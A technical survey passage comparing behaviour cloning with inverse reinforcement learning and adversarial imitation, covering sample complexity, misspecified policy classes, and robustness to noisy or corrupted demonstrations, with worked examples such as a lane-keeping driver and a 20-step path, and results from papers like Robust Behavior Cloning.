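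Mistakes still compound, but p, the rate of mistakes per decision, is smaller. If a clone's mistakes are spread evenly over the run, it disagrees with the data about pHN times in N demonstrations of H decisions. The data are therefore enough to rule out any policy whose p is much above 1/(HN), whereas the tabular argument only bounds p at order 1/N. This smaller p cancels one factor of H from the H² in the classical bound. With up to one unit of reward per decision, R equals H, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon.

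This requires that what the learner picks up at one step also applies at the others. In the example with 100 states, suppose there are two actions. If the policy is the same at every step, there are 2^100 possible policies, and the formula gives a shortfall of 5 with about 5,800 demonstrations. If the right action can differ at each of the 50 steps, there are 2^5000 policies, and the same shortfall requires about 278,000 demonstrations, because log|Π| now grows with the horizon. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse this second case, so the two results are consistent.

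Most practical datasets are closer to the first case. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all empirical work shares parameters across steps, for example by using a neural network with the same weights throughout a run. They tested the prediction by training clones with the same architecture as the demonstrator, scaling the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1. The shortfall did not depend on the horizon on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and fell slightly as runs got longer on the Atari game BeamRider. It rose with the horizon on a task of closing brackets in the right order, but longer sequences in that task also require a more complex policy. Because the clones could all represent the demonstrator's policy, these experiments don't show what happens when a clone can't.

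A demonstrator who varies their actions is more expensive to imitate. The main term of the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2\,\log|\Pi|}{N}}$$

so halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations, not twice as many. Here σ_a² measures how much the demonstrator's varying choices affect the expected return. A driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, equally well, has a σ_a² of zero and costs nothing extra. In the worst case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations again grows with H², and Foster and colleagues prove that demonstrator queries can't prevent this.

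### Policy classes and reward classes

IRL searches over rewards, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the size of the reward class. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make this dependence explicit with an algorithm called MB-AIL. In each round, it runs the current policy and picks a reward that separates the demonstrations from the runs so far. It then keeps every transition model that fits those runs well and plans the next policy with whichever of these models predicts the most reward. MB-AIL uses the demonstrations to narrow down the reward and gets the transitions from the simulator.

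Li, Zhou and Zhang compare the number of demonstrations adversarial imitation needs with the number BC needs according to Foster and colleagues. In the table, Δ is the acceptable shortfall as a fraction of the maximum return, and 𝓡 is the reward class. The table omits constants and smaller terms. Li, Zhou and Zhang use σ² for both methods, but the methods depend on different variances. Adversarial imitation depends on σ_r², the variance of the total reward over runs, which includes variation from random transitions.

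| Transitions | Demonstrator | BC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | $\sigma_a^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\Delta^2$ | $\sigma_r^2\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\Delta^2$ |
| random | deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\Delta$ | $\sigma_r^2\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\Delta^2$ |
| deterministic | random | $\sigma_a^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\Delta^2$ | $\sigma_r^2\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\Delta^2$ |
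| deterministic | deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\Delta$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\Delta$ |

The second row describes the lane, where the driver is consistent but the car drifts at random. BC can learn how to steer when at the edge from a single visit. Adversarial imitation has to match how often the driver is at the edge, which the recordings give only a rough estimate of. In ten runs of three decisions each, the driver reaches the edge 3.6 times on average, but two or five times would not be unusual.

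Which method in this row needs fewer demonstrations depends on the accuracy required. For the earlier example of 2^100 policies, log|Π| is about 69. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, log|𝓡| is roughly 5. The variance of a total between 0 and 1 is at most ¼. For a shortfall of Δ = 0.1, BC needs about 690 demonstrations and adversarial imitation at most 125. For Δ = 0.01, the figures are 6,900 and 12,500. The two figures are equal at a shortfall of about 2%, though the missing constants could change that value a lot. With only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

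*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies IRL with an entropy term, the form behind both maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL, and shows that it is closely related to BC. Each candidate reward, together with the transitions, determines one policy. When transitions are deterministic, choosing a reward by IRL is equivalent to choosing the policy among these that makes the demonstrations most likely, which is BC with a restricted policy class. The simulator is used to work out which policies belong to that class. When transitions are random, the two criteria differ on a finite dataset by a term that reflects chance outcomes in the recorded runs.

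For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the distance between the demonstrator's distribution over runs and the learner's provably falls as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Earlier IRL analyses had 1/√N. In a deterministic task with a demonstrator that the reward class can reproduce, the distance is of order d/N. BC has the same rate when d features describe the policy directly. IRL is therefore preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is not, and BC when a simple policy fits the demonstrator but no reward in the class would produce the demonstrator's behaviour.

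The 1/N rate applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and return need not improve at the same rate. The policies in this analysis are stochastic, and for such policies the bound of Foster and colleagues contains the square root of a closely related distance. The shortfall in return may therefore still fall only as 1/√N, consistent with the table. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments.

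Li, Zhou and Zhang did run some, on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each and three random seeds:

| Average return | Demonstrator | BC | GAIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

BC reached 79%, 58% and 6% of the demonstrator's return, so the simulator clearly helped when there were few demonstrations. How a method uses the simulator also matters a lot, since GAIL had one too and reached only 27% on Humanoid.

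### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

The bounds for BC given so far assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. When it doesn't, the problem is *misspecified*, which is common in practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures at a junction, and a humanoid robot whose body differs from a person's. Even a robot of the same model as the one that recorded the demonstrations can differ from it because of wear. More data doesn't remove the error that misspecification causes.

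Suppose the learner's camera in the lane example can tell grass from road but can't tell the centre of the road from the edge. On a long drive, the good driver is in the centre for five sixths of the decisions and at the edge for one sixth. BC treats both positions as one situation, "road", in which the driver held five times out of six, so the clone holds with that probability. Even if the clone always steers back from the grass, it spends 36% of its time on the grass.

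The same learner could always steer, so that the car zigzags between the centre and the edge and never touches the grass. This policy disagrees with the driver at five decisions out of six, but steering in the centre is harmless, while holding at the edge puts the car on the grass. A few minutes in a simulator would show this difference, which the recordings don't. If IRL compares only the time spent in each state, always steering is the closest match this learner can achieve. If the reward can also depend on the action, the clone is closer to the driver than the zigzag is, and IRL loses its advantage. A simulator therefore helps here only if the reward class leaves out differences that don't matter.

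Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, quantified how much misspecification can hurt BC. They use the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over runs, which is zero when the two are identical. If the best policy in the class is at distance 0.001 from the demonstrator, log-loss BC can return one at a distance of order 0.001 × H, or about 0.05 for 50 decisions. This dependence on the horizon H remains even with unlimited clean data. If the class contains policies that give some actions zero probability, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Foster and colleagues prove a horizon-free bound for BC under misspecification, but it requires the best policy in the class to be close to the demonstrator in χ² divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small.

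A better loss function solves only part of the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a loss over single steps incurs a factor of order H in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator. Recordings alone contain enough information to keep the factor constant, but the estimator that does so is impractical to compute. For one standard family of models, they show under a cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor.

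Espinosa-Dice and colleagues nevertheless call interaction fundamentally necessary under misspecification. The two claims are compatible, because a guarantee of coming within a constant multiple of the smallest possible distance is useful only if that distance is small. The zigzag driver almost never produces a run that the good driver would produce, so no guarantee of this kind would lead a learner to the zigzag driver.

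IRL has its own difficulty with misspecification. Finding a good policy from the starting state can take very long, so practice runs often start from states in the demonstrations instead. But a robot may then learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also start runs from states in other data, which may include suboptimal robot demonstrations, but don't use these data to learn the reward. In their control and locomotion experiments, this improved IRL when the extra states covered those that the best achievable policy visits.

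They also give a guarantee for a learner that knows the transitions. The learner's shortfall is at most three times the effective horizon, multiplied by the distance between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the nearest one the learner can produce, plus a term that falls as 1/√N. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically. But it is informative only if that distance is below one third, and the method behind it is not designed to limit computation.

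### When a simulator saves demonstrations

If the policy class is small and contains the demonstrator's policy, a simulator does little to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method falls short of the demonstrator's return by at least a constant times H/N, even if it knows the transitions and can query the demonstrator. BC already achieves that rate. BC also has the advantage when the demonstrator is consistent, the environment is very unpredictable, and the learner has to come very close to the demonstrator's return.

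A simulator reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the right action depends on the step and the learner can't apply what it learns at one step to another, when a few features describe the reward but the policy is complicated, or when the learner can't reproduce what the demonstrator does. The first saving doesn't require knowing the transitions exactly. According to the survey of earlier results by Li, Zhou and Zhang, an algorithm that learns the transitions by interaction needs the same order of demonstrations as MIMIC-MD. In the example with 100 states and two actions, however, its guarantee requires about 100 million simulated runs.

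Training BC on a quarter, a half and all of the demonstrations and comparing the clones' returns gives some indication of which situation applies. If the return is still rising steeply with the full set, the clone needs more data, and a simulator may substitute for some of the missing demonstrations. If the return has levelled off well below the demonstrator's and a larger network doesn't help, the learner probably can't represent the demonstrator's policy, and more clean demonstrations won't bring its return up to the demonstrator's.

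## What each approach learns when the bad demonstrations are left in

More data brings both approaches closer to the demonstrator's return when the demonstrations are clean, but bad demonstrations leave a gap that more data doesn't close. To measure this gap, suppose the data are unlimited and the policy class contains every possible policy, so that the bad demonstrations cause all of the remaining shortfall.

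*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes BC's poor results on noisy data to its loss, which trains the robot to imitate the incorrect examples along with the correct ones. This would happen even with unlimited data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the poor results to overfitting, which can happen with a small dataset but isn't the whole explanation.

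### Whole trajectories from a worse policy

Let δ again be the share of runs that come from a worse policy, with all runs equally long. An unrestricted clone matches the recorded proportions of actions in each state. If the good policy visits state s with frequency d_good(s) and the bad policy with frequency d_bad(s), the clone is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{(1-\delta)\,d_{\text{good}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{good}}(a \mid s) + \delta\,d_{\text{bad}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{bad}}(a \mid s)}{(1-\delta)\,d_{\text{good}}(s) + \delta\,d_{\text{bad}}(s)}$$

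The bad policy's share of the recorded decisions differs from state to state. If 30% of the runs are bad and the bad policy visits a certain state three times as often as the good one, it supplies 0.9/(0.7 + 0.9), or 56%, of the decisions recorded there. In a state that only the bad policy visits, the clone copies only the bad policy.

IRL with an unrestricted reward aims for the occupancy measure of the data, which is the mixture (1 − δ)ρ_good + δρ_bad. Two facts that Ho and Ermon use in their proof show that this leads to the same policy:

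1. A set of linear equations describes which occupancy measures are possible. Roughly, the time spent in a state must equal the time spent arriving there. Since ρ_good and ρ_bad both satisfy the equations, any weighted average of them does too, so some single policy produces the mixture.
2. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure. To find it, divide each entry by the total for its state.

Applying the second step to the mixture gives the formula for the clone. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, derive the same kind of mixture for methods that match occupancy measures, including GAIL. (Their printed formula puts state-action frequencies in the weights, but the probabilities only add up to one with state frequencies.)

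The result holds in the lane example. Suppose again that each run has three decisions and that one run in ten comes from the driver who always holds. Both drivers reach the edge equally often, so the clone holds there 10% of the time. It is at the edge for the second decision with probability 0.2, so it is on the verge for the third with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The share in the data is the same, because the driver who always holds supplies a tenth of the runs and ends up on the verge in a fifth of them.

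Behaviour cloning (BC) and occupancy matching both match the occupancy measure of the data, so their return is the average of the good and bad returns, weighted by their shares of the data. If the good runs earn 100, the bad ones earn 20 and 30% are bad, both methods earn 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. A simulator can change how many demonstrations the learner needs to get close to 76, but it doesn't raise that limit. On simulated robots with finite data, Tangkaratt and colleagues found that both BC and GAIL got worse as the share of bad data rose.

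An average of 76 can come from very different runs. The recorded runs earn either 100 or 20, but the learner makes a new choice in every state, so it may start a run like a good operator and continue like a bad one. Many of its runs may therefore earn between 20 and 100.

The equality is exact for the endless, discounted tasks that Ho and Ermon analyse, and for runs of fixed length if the policy can depend on the step number. Without the step number, a clone can deviate somewhat from the average. On a long drive, for example, the driver who always holds goes off the road early. The clone may go off at any time, so it spends less time on the grass.

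### Right actions that the log stored wrongly

Recording errors change the comparison because the recorded states still come from good behaviour. In a typical case described by Yu, Han and Tsang (2024) in *USN*, a company saves money by recording an expert's drive and hiring amateurs to label each image with a command such as "left" or "straight". The amateurs mislabel some confusing images at junctions, but the car in the recording still takes the right road.

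In a simple example, an agent must take 20 steps along a narrow path. At each step, the action "forward" leads to the next one and "aside" ends the run. The expert always goes forward, but a random 10% of its actions are wrongly recorded as "aside". A clone that samples its actions in the recorded proportions steps aside with probability 0.1 each time, so it finishes with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

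Occupancy matching has to consider where those actions lead. To compare runs of different lengths, count 20 decisions for every run and assign those after an early end to a state called "over". The occupancy measures at step h are then as follows, before dividing by 20:

| | Data | Expert | Clone that samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward at step h | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9^h |
| aside at step h | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.9^(h−1) |
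| over | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.9^(h−1) |

The total-variation distance between two such measures is the sum of the differences over the entries where the first is larger than the second. The data exceed the expert by 0.1 at each of the 20 steps, in the row for "aside", so the expert's distance from the data is 20 × 0.1/20 = 0.10. The clone exceeds the data only in the row for "over". Its average excess there is 1 − 8.78/20, where 8.78 is the sum of 0.9^(h−1) over the 20 steps, so its distance from the data is 0.56. The clone copies the proportions at every step perfectly, but it spends more than half its time in a state that the data don't contain.

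The closest policy that the rules of the path allow is close to the expert too. Let q_h be the probability that a policy goes forward at all of the first h steps, and w_h = q_(h−1) − q_h the probability that it steps aside at step h. Its distance to the data is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{h=1}^{20}\Big[\max(0.9-q_h,\,0)+\max(0.1-w_h,\,0)\Big]$$

Suppose no w_h is above 0.1. The second terms then add up to 1 + q_20, which is 2 minus the total probability of stepping aside. If q_20 is at least 0.9, the whole sum is at least 1.9. If q_20 is lower, the first term of the last step adds 0.9 − q_20, and the whole sum is again at least 1.9. If some w_h is above 0.1, the sum is larger, because the excess doesn't reduce the second term any further. The smallest possible distance is therefore 1.9/20, or 0.095.

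A policy can reach that minimum with q_20 below 0.9 only if it has no shortage of "forward" at earlier steps, so q_19 is at least 0.9. It then steps aside at the last step with probability at most 0.1, so q_20 is at least 0.8. Every closest policy therefore finishes between 80% and 90% of its runs, compared with 12% for the clone.

The benefit depends on how the method measures distance. For the same problem with GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence, the numerical solution is a policy that finishes about 84% of the time. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the learner, the best policy steps aside at step h with probability 0.1/(21 − h) and finishes 69% of the time. These figures leave out GAIL's entropy bonus.

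*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives an algorithm, TV-AIL, that finds a policy at nearly the smallest total-variation distance. It applies IRL's usual alternating updates to state-action frequencies and derives the final policy from their average over all rounds. The policy's frequencies come from the simulator or a known transition model. Under either, no policy can step aside at step 7 and still arrive at step 8, although the log contains such cases.

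If only the stored actions are unreliable, the learner can also ignore them. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner tries out actions in the environment and trains a model to infer which action leads from one state to another. It then uses this model to fill in the demonstrator's actions and applies BC. On the path, only "forward" leads from step 7 to step 8, so the model would restore every label except perhaps the last, if the log doesn't show the state that followed.

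The method is less certain where several actions can lead to the same next state, as when the car moves from the centre of the lane to the edge. An adversarial method can also compare pairs of successive states without using the actions. Burnwal and colleagues warn that this assumes the learner can make the same transitions as the demonstrator. They also warn that matching only the time spent in each state does not generally ensure similar behaviour.

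The path example describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. Yu and colleagues report that, in practice, earlier imitation methods don't reach the expert's performance when the action labels are noisy, especially when the errors depend on the state.

### Wrong actions that the demonstrator really took

Suppose the demonstrator on the path really does step aside by mistake 10% of the time. *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* models such data with two actions per step, the one the demonstrator intended and the noisy one they executed. Only the executed action is recorded, and it determines the next state.

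Only 12% of the recorded runs now finish, and the rest stop where the demonstrator stepped aside. The data's occupancy measure therefore equals the clone's column in the table. Occupancy matching can reach a distance of zero with a policy that finishes 12% of the time. The faultless expert is 0.60 away from the data, so a perfect matcher would move away from the expert's behaviour.

The simulator no longer helps because every recorded transition is consistent with it. A demonstrator who makes random mistakes is following another policy, and both approaches learn that policy. Sriraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning with the log loss is guaranteed to come close to the noisy demonstrator, not to the clean policy behind the noise.

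Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, analyse the loss when the demonstrator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In a state where the demonstrator makes a first mistake in some runs and acts correctly in others, the loss splits into a term with weight 1 − ε that draws the clone towards the correct action and a term with weight ε that draws it towards the mistakes. Their lower bound on the return falls as the average of (1 − ε)^t over the run falls. For ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, this average is 0.44, which is also the share of decisions that the sampling clone makes before its run ends.

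### Choosing from a short list of rewards

So far, IRL could choose any reward, including one that explains the bad behaviour. The result changes if it has only a few candidates to choose from. Suppose there are two, one that rewards arriving at A and one that rewards arriving at B. At a fork, seven of ten demonstrations turn towards A and three towards B. The method assumes that a demonstrator turns towards the intended goal 90% of the time, so each demonstration is nine times more likely under the reward for the goal it turned towards than under the other.

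If both goals are equally likely at the start, each run to A multiplies the odds for A by nine and each run to B divides them by nine. Seven runs to A and three to B therefore give odds of 9^7/9^3 = 9^4, or 6,561 to 1, for A. A planner that optimises for the likelier goal goes to A every time, while a clone that samples its actions goes there 70% of the time.

| Runs to A out of ten | Odds for A | Planner goes to A | Sampling clone goes to A |
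|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 6,561 | never | 30% |
| 4 | 1 to 81 | never | 40% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | undecided | 50% |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | always | 60% |
| 7 | 6,561 to 1 | always | 70% |

If A is the right destination, the planner does better than the clone when most of the runs are good and worse when most are bad. With three good runs out of ten, the clone succeeds 30% of the time and the planner never does. More data cannot change this, because it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone which group is good.

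The odds are a poor guide to how reliable the answer is, because they assume that demonstrators turn the right way 90% of the time, and at most 70% of these did. Assuming 70% instead gives odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, and the planner still chooses A. The answer also depends on which runs happen to be in the dataset. If each run independently has a 30% chance of being bad, a dataset of ten runs has a bad majority about 5% of the time and a tie about 10% of the time. With 100 runs, a bad majority is extremely unlikely.

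The planner does not reproduce the mixture because neither candidate reward makes it best to go to A seven times out of ten. When the minority is bad, limiting IRL to a small class of rewards therefore filters it out. Ho and Ermon list this restriction as a disadvantage, because IRL has to explain the demonstrations using a reward from that class, and expert-like behaviour is not guaranteed unless the class contains the true reward.

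A short list of candidate rewards can also filter out good behaviour. Suppose the drivers to A took a longer road to avoid a school. Neither reward includes a term for the school, so the planner takes the shortest road, which goes past it. The clone would have copied the detour on most of its trips to A.

How IRL trains its policy matters as much as the list of reward features. If the reward can be any weighted sum of "arrives at A" and "arrives at B", maximum-entropy IRL learns weights that differ by log(7/3), or about 0.85, so that its policy goes to A 70% of the time, exactly like the clone. A policy trained to maximise the same reward without the entropy bonus always goes to A. Whether IRL ignores a bad minority therefore depends partly on whether the final policy samples its actions or always chooses the best one.

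### Choosing the most frequent action

Instead of sampling, a BC clone can always take the most frequent action in the data for its current state. At the fork, this clone goes to A every time, as the planner does. On the path, it goes forward at every step and always finishes, and it doesn't need a simulator. In any state that the data cover well, it recovers the expert's action if the expert always acts the same way there and that action is more common in the data than any wrong action.

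Sasaki and Yamashina's method trains the clone to concentrate on the most common recorded action, which is close to the expert's when errors are rare. The algorithm that Sriraman and colleagues propose for unknown noise also chooses the most probable action, but it relies on querying the demonstrator too.

On the 20-step path, the type of fault determines which method does best. The table gives the share of runs that each one finishes with unlimited data, using total variation for occupancy matching:

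| Fault | Clone that samples | Clone that takes the most frequent action | Occupancy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| log stores 10% of actions wrongly, at random | 12% | 100% | 80–90% |
| log always stores "aside" at step 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| demonstrator steps aside 10% of the time, at random | 12% | 100% | 12% |
| demonstrator always steps aside at step 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Occupancy matching has a clear advantage only in the second row, where every recorded action at step 10 is the same error, so taking the most frequent action doesn't help. But all the recorded runs continue to step 20. If a policy steps aside at step 10 with probability w, it matches the data better by w at that step and worse by w at each of the ten steps after it. Its distance from the data is (1 + 9w)/20, which is smallest when w is zero.

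The correction depends on later steps, so a repeated error at the last step would remain. The second way Yu and colleagues describe to reduce expert labelling could produce such errors. It trains a predictor on a few expert annotations and uses it to label the rest, and the predictor is likely to mislabel similar states in the same way every time.

Taking the most frequent action can also make matters worse when whole trajectories are bad. If each policy always acts the same way in the state where the bad policy supplied 56% of the decisions, a clone that samples its actions takes the good one there 44% of the time, while a clone that takes the most frequent action never does. On the verge in the lane example, every recorded decision is "hold", so neither clone gets back on the road.

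Small samples cause a further problem, because the clone copies the majority action in each state separately. Suppose only three runs pass through each of many states, and each run independently has a 30% chance of being bad. At least two of the three are then bad in about 22% of the states, and the clone takes the wrong action there. A planner with a short list of goals combines the evidence from all the states, so bad majorities in a few of them don't mislead it. A neural network also shares some evidence between similar states. Yu and colleagues rely on the observation that networks tend to learn the majority labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so the length of training affects how many errors the clone copies.

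For continuous actions, many BC implementations minimise the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action, which makes the best prediction the average of the recorded actions. If 85% of the recorded steering angles are the correct 0.2 and 15% are 1, the clone steers at 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.32, an angle that appears nowhere in the data. If the loss is the absolute difference instead, the best prediction is the median, which is still 0.2.

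Averaging can fail with good data too. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that averages their actions will hit it. So when a paper reports that BC failed on noisy demonstrations, it is worth checking which loss was used and whether the clone sampled its actions.

### An early experiment with noisy experts

*Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) gives some early evidence on how the two approaches cope with execution errors. It tested them on four simulated tasks in which the learner had to reach any goal on request. The tasks were moving a point through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a point, picking up a block with a robot arm, and stacking two blocks with a robot arm. The learners had 20 demonstrations per task.

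To make the expert unreliable, Ding and colleagues replaced its action with a random one 40%, 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in the four tasks. In the first three, they also added random noise to the remaining actions. The expert carried out these noisy actions.

When the demonstrations were noisy, adding a BC loss to an ordinary reinforcement learning method barely improved on that method alone. Methods that used a GAIL-style classifier could still benefit from much noisier experts. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier can reward any move in the right direction, whereas BC tries to reproduce one particular action.

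The learners in this experiment also received a reward for reaching goals, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the path example, where occupancy matching copied execution errors as faithfully as the clone did. In the combined method, goalGAIL, the classifier's reward initially had a weight of only 0.1, and the goal reward made up the rest. A learner with such a reward can learn that the expert's random moves are useless. With clean demonstrations, GAIL without the goal reward learned quickly at first but then levelled off at a lower performance.

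The experiment trained BC with squared error, which pulls its predictions toward the average recorded action. If the random actions average zero and the expert acts randomly 40% of the time, that average is only 60% of the intended movement. Averaging may therefore explain part of BC's poor result. The experiment didn't include a clone that chose the most frequent action, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the loss and how much from the classifier and the simulator.

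## Making behaviour cloning robust without a simulator

On the 20-step path, a clone that takes the most frequent recorded action finishes every run despite random errors in the demonstrations, and it needs no simulator. But counting actions works only where the same state recurs. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so most recorded states have only one action each. Robust versions of BC therefore judge state-action pairs or whole runs in other ways, and the choice between them depends on what one can safely assume about the bad data.

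### Robust Behavior Cloning

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) allows an adversary to replace any share ε of the recorded pairs with anything, as long as ε is below one half. BC is vulnerable to this because it minimises an average, and a single extreme value can move an average by any amount. A classical remedy is the median of means, which splits the values into random batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. If five batches average 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 40, the mean of these averages is 8.8 but their median is 1.0.

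Robust Behavior Cloning (RBC) applies this idea to the training loss. It trains two policies, π, which it returns at the end, and a rival π′. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Shuffle all the recorded pairs into random batches of b pairs, where b is at most 1/(3ε).
2. On each batch, compute the average negative log-likelihood ℓ of both policies and subtract the rival's from π's.
3. Pick the batch with the median difference.
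4. On that batch alone, adjust π by gradient descent to lower the difference, and π′ by gradient ascent to raise it.

The aim is to solve

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_{j}\big[\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big]$$

where j numbers the batches. Some batches are hard for any policy, and the subtraction cancels much of that difficulty. A policy scores well if no rival clearly beats it on a typical batch. The rival's loss enters with a minus sign, so step 4 makes both policies fit the chosen batch better, and the comparison between them serves to choose the batch. The theory covers an exact solution of the formula. The four steps are a heuristic for finding one, since the problem is not convex.

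### Why the batches must be small

If 15% of the pairs are bad, 1/(3ε) is 2.2, so a batch can have at most two pairs. Both are clean with probability 0.85², or about 72%. With 20 pairs per batch, only 4% of the batches would be clean, and the median would offer no protection. In general, εn bad pairs can spoil at most εn of the n/b batches, or a share of εb, and the rule keeps this share at or below one third.

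| Bad share of pairs | Largest batch allowed | Clean batches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 10% | 3 | 73% |
| 15% | 2 | 72% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% |
| 33% | 1 | 67% |
| 40% | none | – |

When most batches are clean, the median difference must lie within the range of the clean batches' values. At 15% corruption, even if all the spoiled batches have extreme values on the same side, the median only moves from the middle of the clean batches to about their 69th percentile. The chosen batch may still contain a bad pair if the batch's difference looks ordinary. Liu and colleagues write that their method is guaranteed to remove the outliers from the objective, but the median limits the outliers' influence without necessarily removing them.

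Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any share of bad pairs below one half, but the rule would require batches of less than one pair when that share is above one third. The method might still work between one third and one half with single-pair batches, since most would be clean, but the proof relies on the rule to make two thirds of the batches clean.

Small batches have a drawback even when all the data are good. In the lane example, 88 of the 100 recorded decisions are "centre, hold" and 12 are "edge, steer". BC's average loss separates a policy that favours the driver's choice in both states (0.11) from one that favours holding everywhere (0.37). But 77% of random two-pair batches contain only centre decisions, on which the two policies have the same loss. The median difference in loss across batches is therefore zero, and the two policies score equally under the objective, even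 though one of them drives onto the grass.

More than half the batches contain an edge decision only if b is at least 6, and the rule allows that only when the bad share is at most 5.6%. The heuristic may do better than this calculation suggests, because a batch with an edge decision will sometimes be the median one while the two policies still differ a little in the centre. Even so, RBC looks risky for tasks in which a rare action decides the outcome. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* gives the example of a robot arm, which spends most of its time moving but can't do its job without briefly grasping.

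### What the error bound guarantees

Without constants and the confidence level, the bound on RBC's shortfall is

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}+\tau}$$

where n is the number of recorded pairs, Π the policy class, and H the effective horizon of a discounted task. The term τ is the value of the objective that training reaches. According to Liu and colleagues, one part of it is of order 1/b, and therefore of order ε, and the other part comes from imperfect optimisation.

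They describe the robustness as coming "at no cost of statistical estimation error". This is true of the first term, which is the same as in their bound for BC on clean data, but the second term does not shrink as the dataset grows. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and the constant set to one, the bound becomes H²√ε. No policy can fall short by more than the whole return, which is at most H, so the bound is informative only if H is below 1/√ε. If 1% of the pairs are bad, the task must have fewer than 10 decisions, and if 15% are bad, fewer than three. For a task of 100 decisions, fewer than one pair in 10,000 could be bad.

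Part of this weakness comes from the setting, since no method can avoid some error of order ε against an adversary. Only 12% of the decisions in the lane record are at the edge, so someone who can overwrite 15% of the pairs can change every "steer" there to "hold". A method that uses only state-action pairs could not detect the change, but replaying the recorded actions in a simulator would expose it.

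### How well it worked

In experiments, RBC did far better than its bound. Liu and colleagues tested it on four simulated walking and running robots in PyBullet (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), using demonstrations from trained agents. They picked pairs at random and replaced their actions, either with the extreme values −1 and 1 or with random values in between.

With 60,000 pairs, of which 0 to 20% were bad, RBC stayed close to the expert's reward on all four robots, while plain BC fell steeply. A second test fixed the bad share at 15% and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. RBC nearly matched BC trained on the same number of clean pairs. Plain BC trained on the corrupted pairs did not reach the expert's level even with the largest dataset. RBC took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as BC trained on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's reward.

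More data didn't help plain BC because of its loss function. All the clones minimised squared error, so they learned to predict the average action. If 15% of the actions are extreme values, split equally between −1 and 1, those values average zero and the best prediction is only 85% of the expert's action, however large the dataset. Liu and colleagues did not include a clone trained on the absolute difference, which would have avoided this, so we can't tell how much of RBC's advantage required the median batches.

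The tests also favoured offline methods. The corruption consisted of recording errors, which leave the states clean. BC on clean data reached the expert's level with very few pairs, so Liu and colleagues infer that compounding error may have mattered little on these robots. They did not compare their method with any IRL or adversarial method. Their results therefore show that a simulator was unnecessary for this kind of corruption at up to 20%, but not whether one would have helped with more corruption or with the demonstrator's own mistakes.

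### Reweighting by an earlier clone

The method that Sasaki and Yamashina propose, often called Noisy BC, trains a clone, uses it to weight the data, and trains again. The weight of each recorded action is the probability that the previous clone gave it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)\,\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Suppose 70% of the recorded actions in a state are right and the wrong ones are all the same. The first clone takes the right action 70% of the time. In the second round, the right action has a weight of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, so the new clone takes the right action with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. By the fifth round, the probability is 99%. The procedure gradually turns a clone that samples into one that takes the most frequent action.

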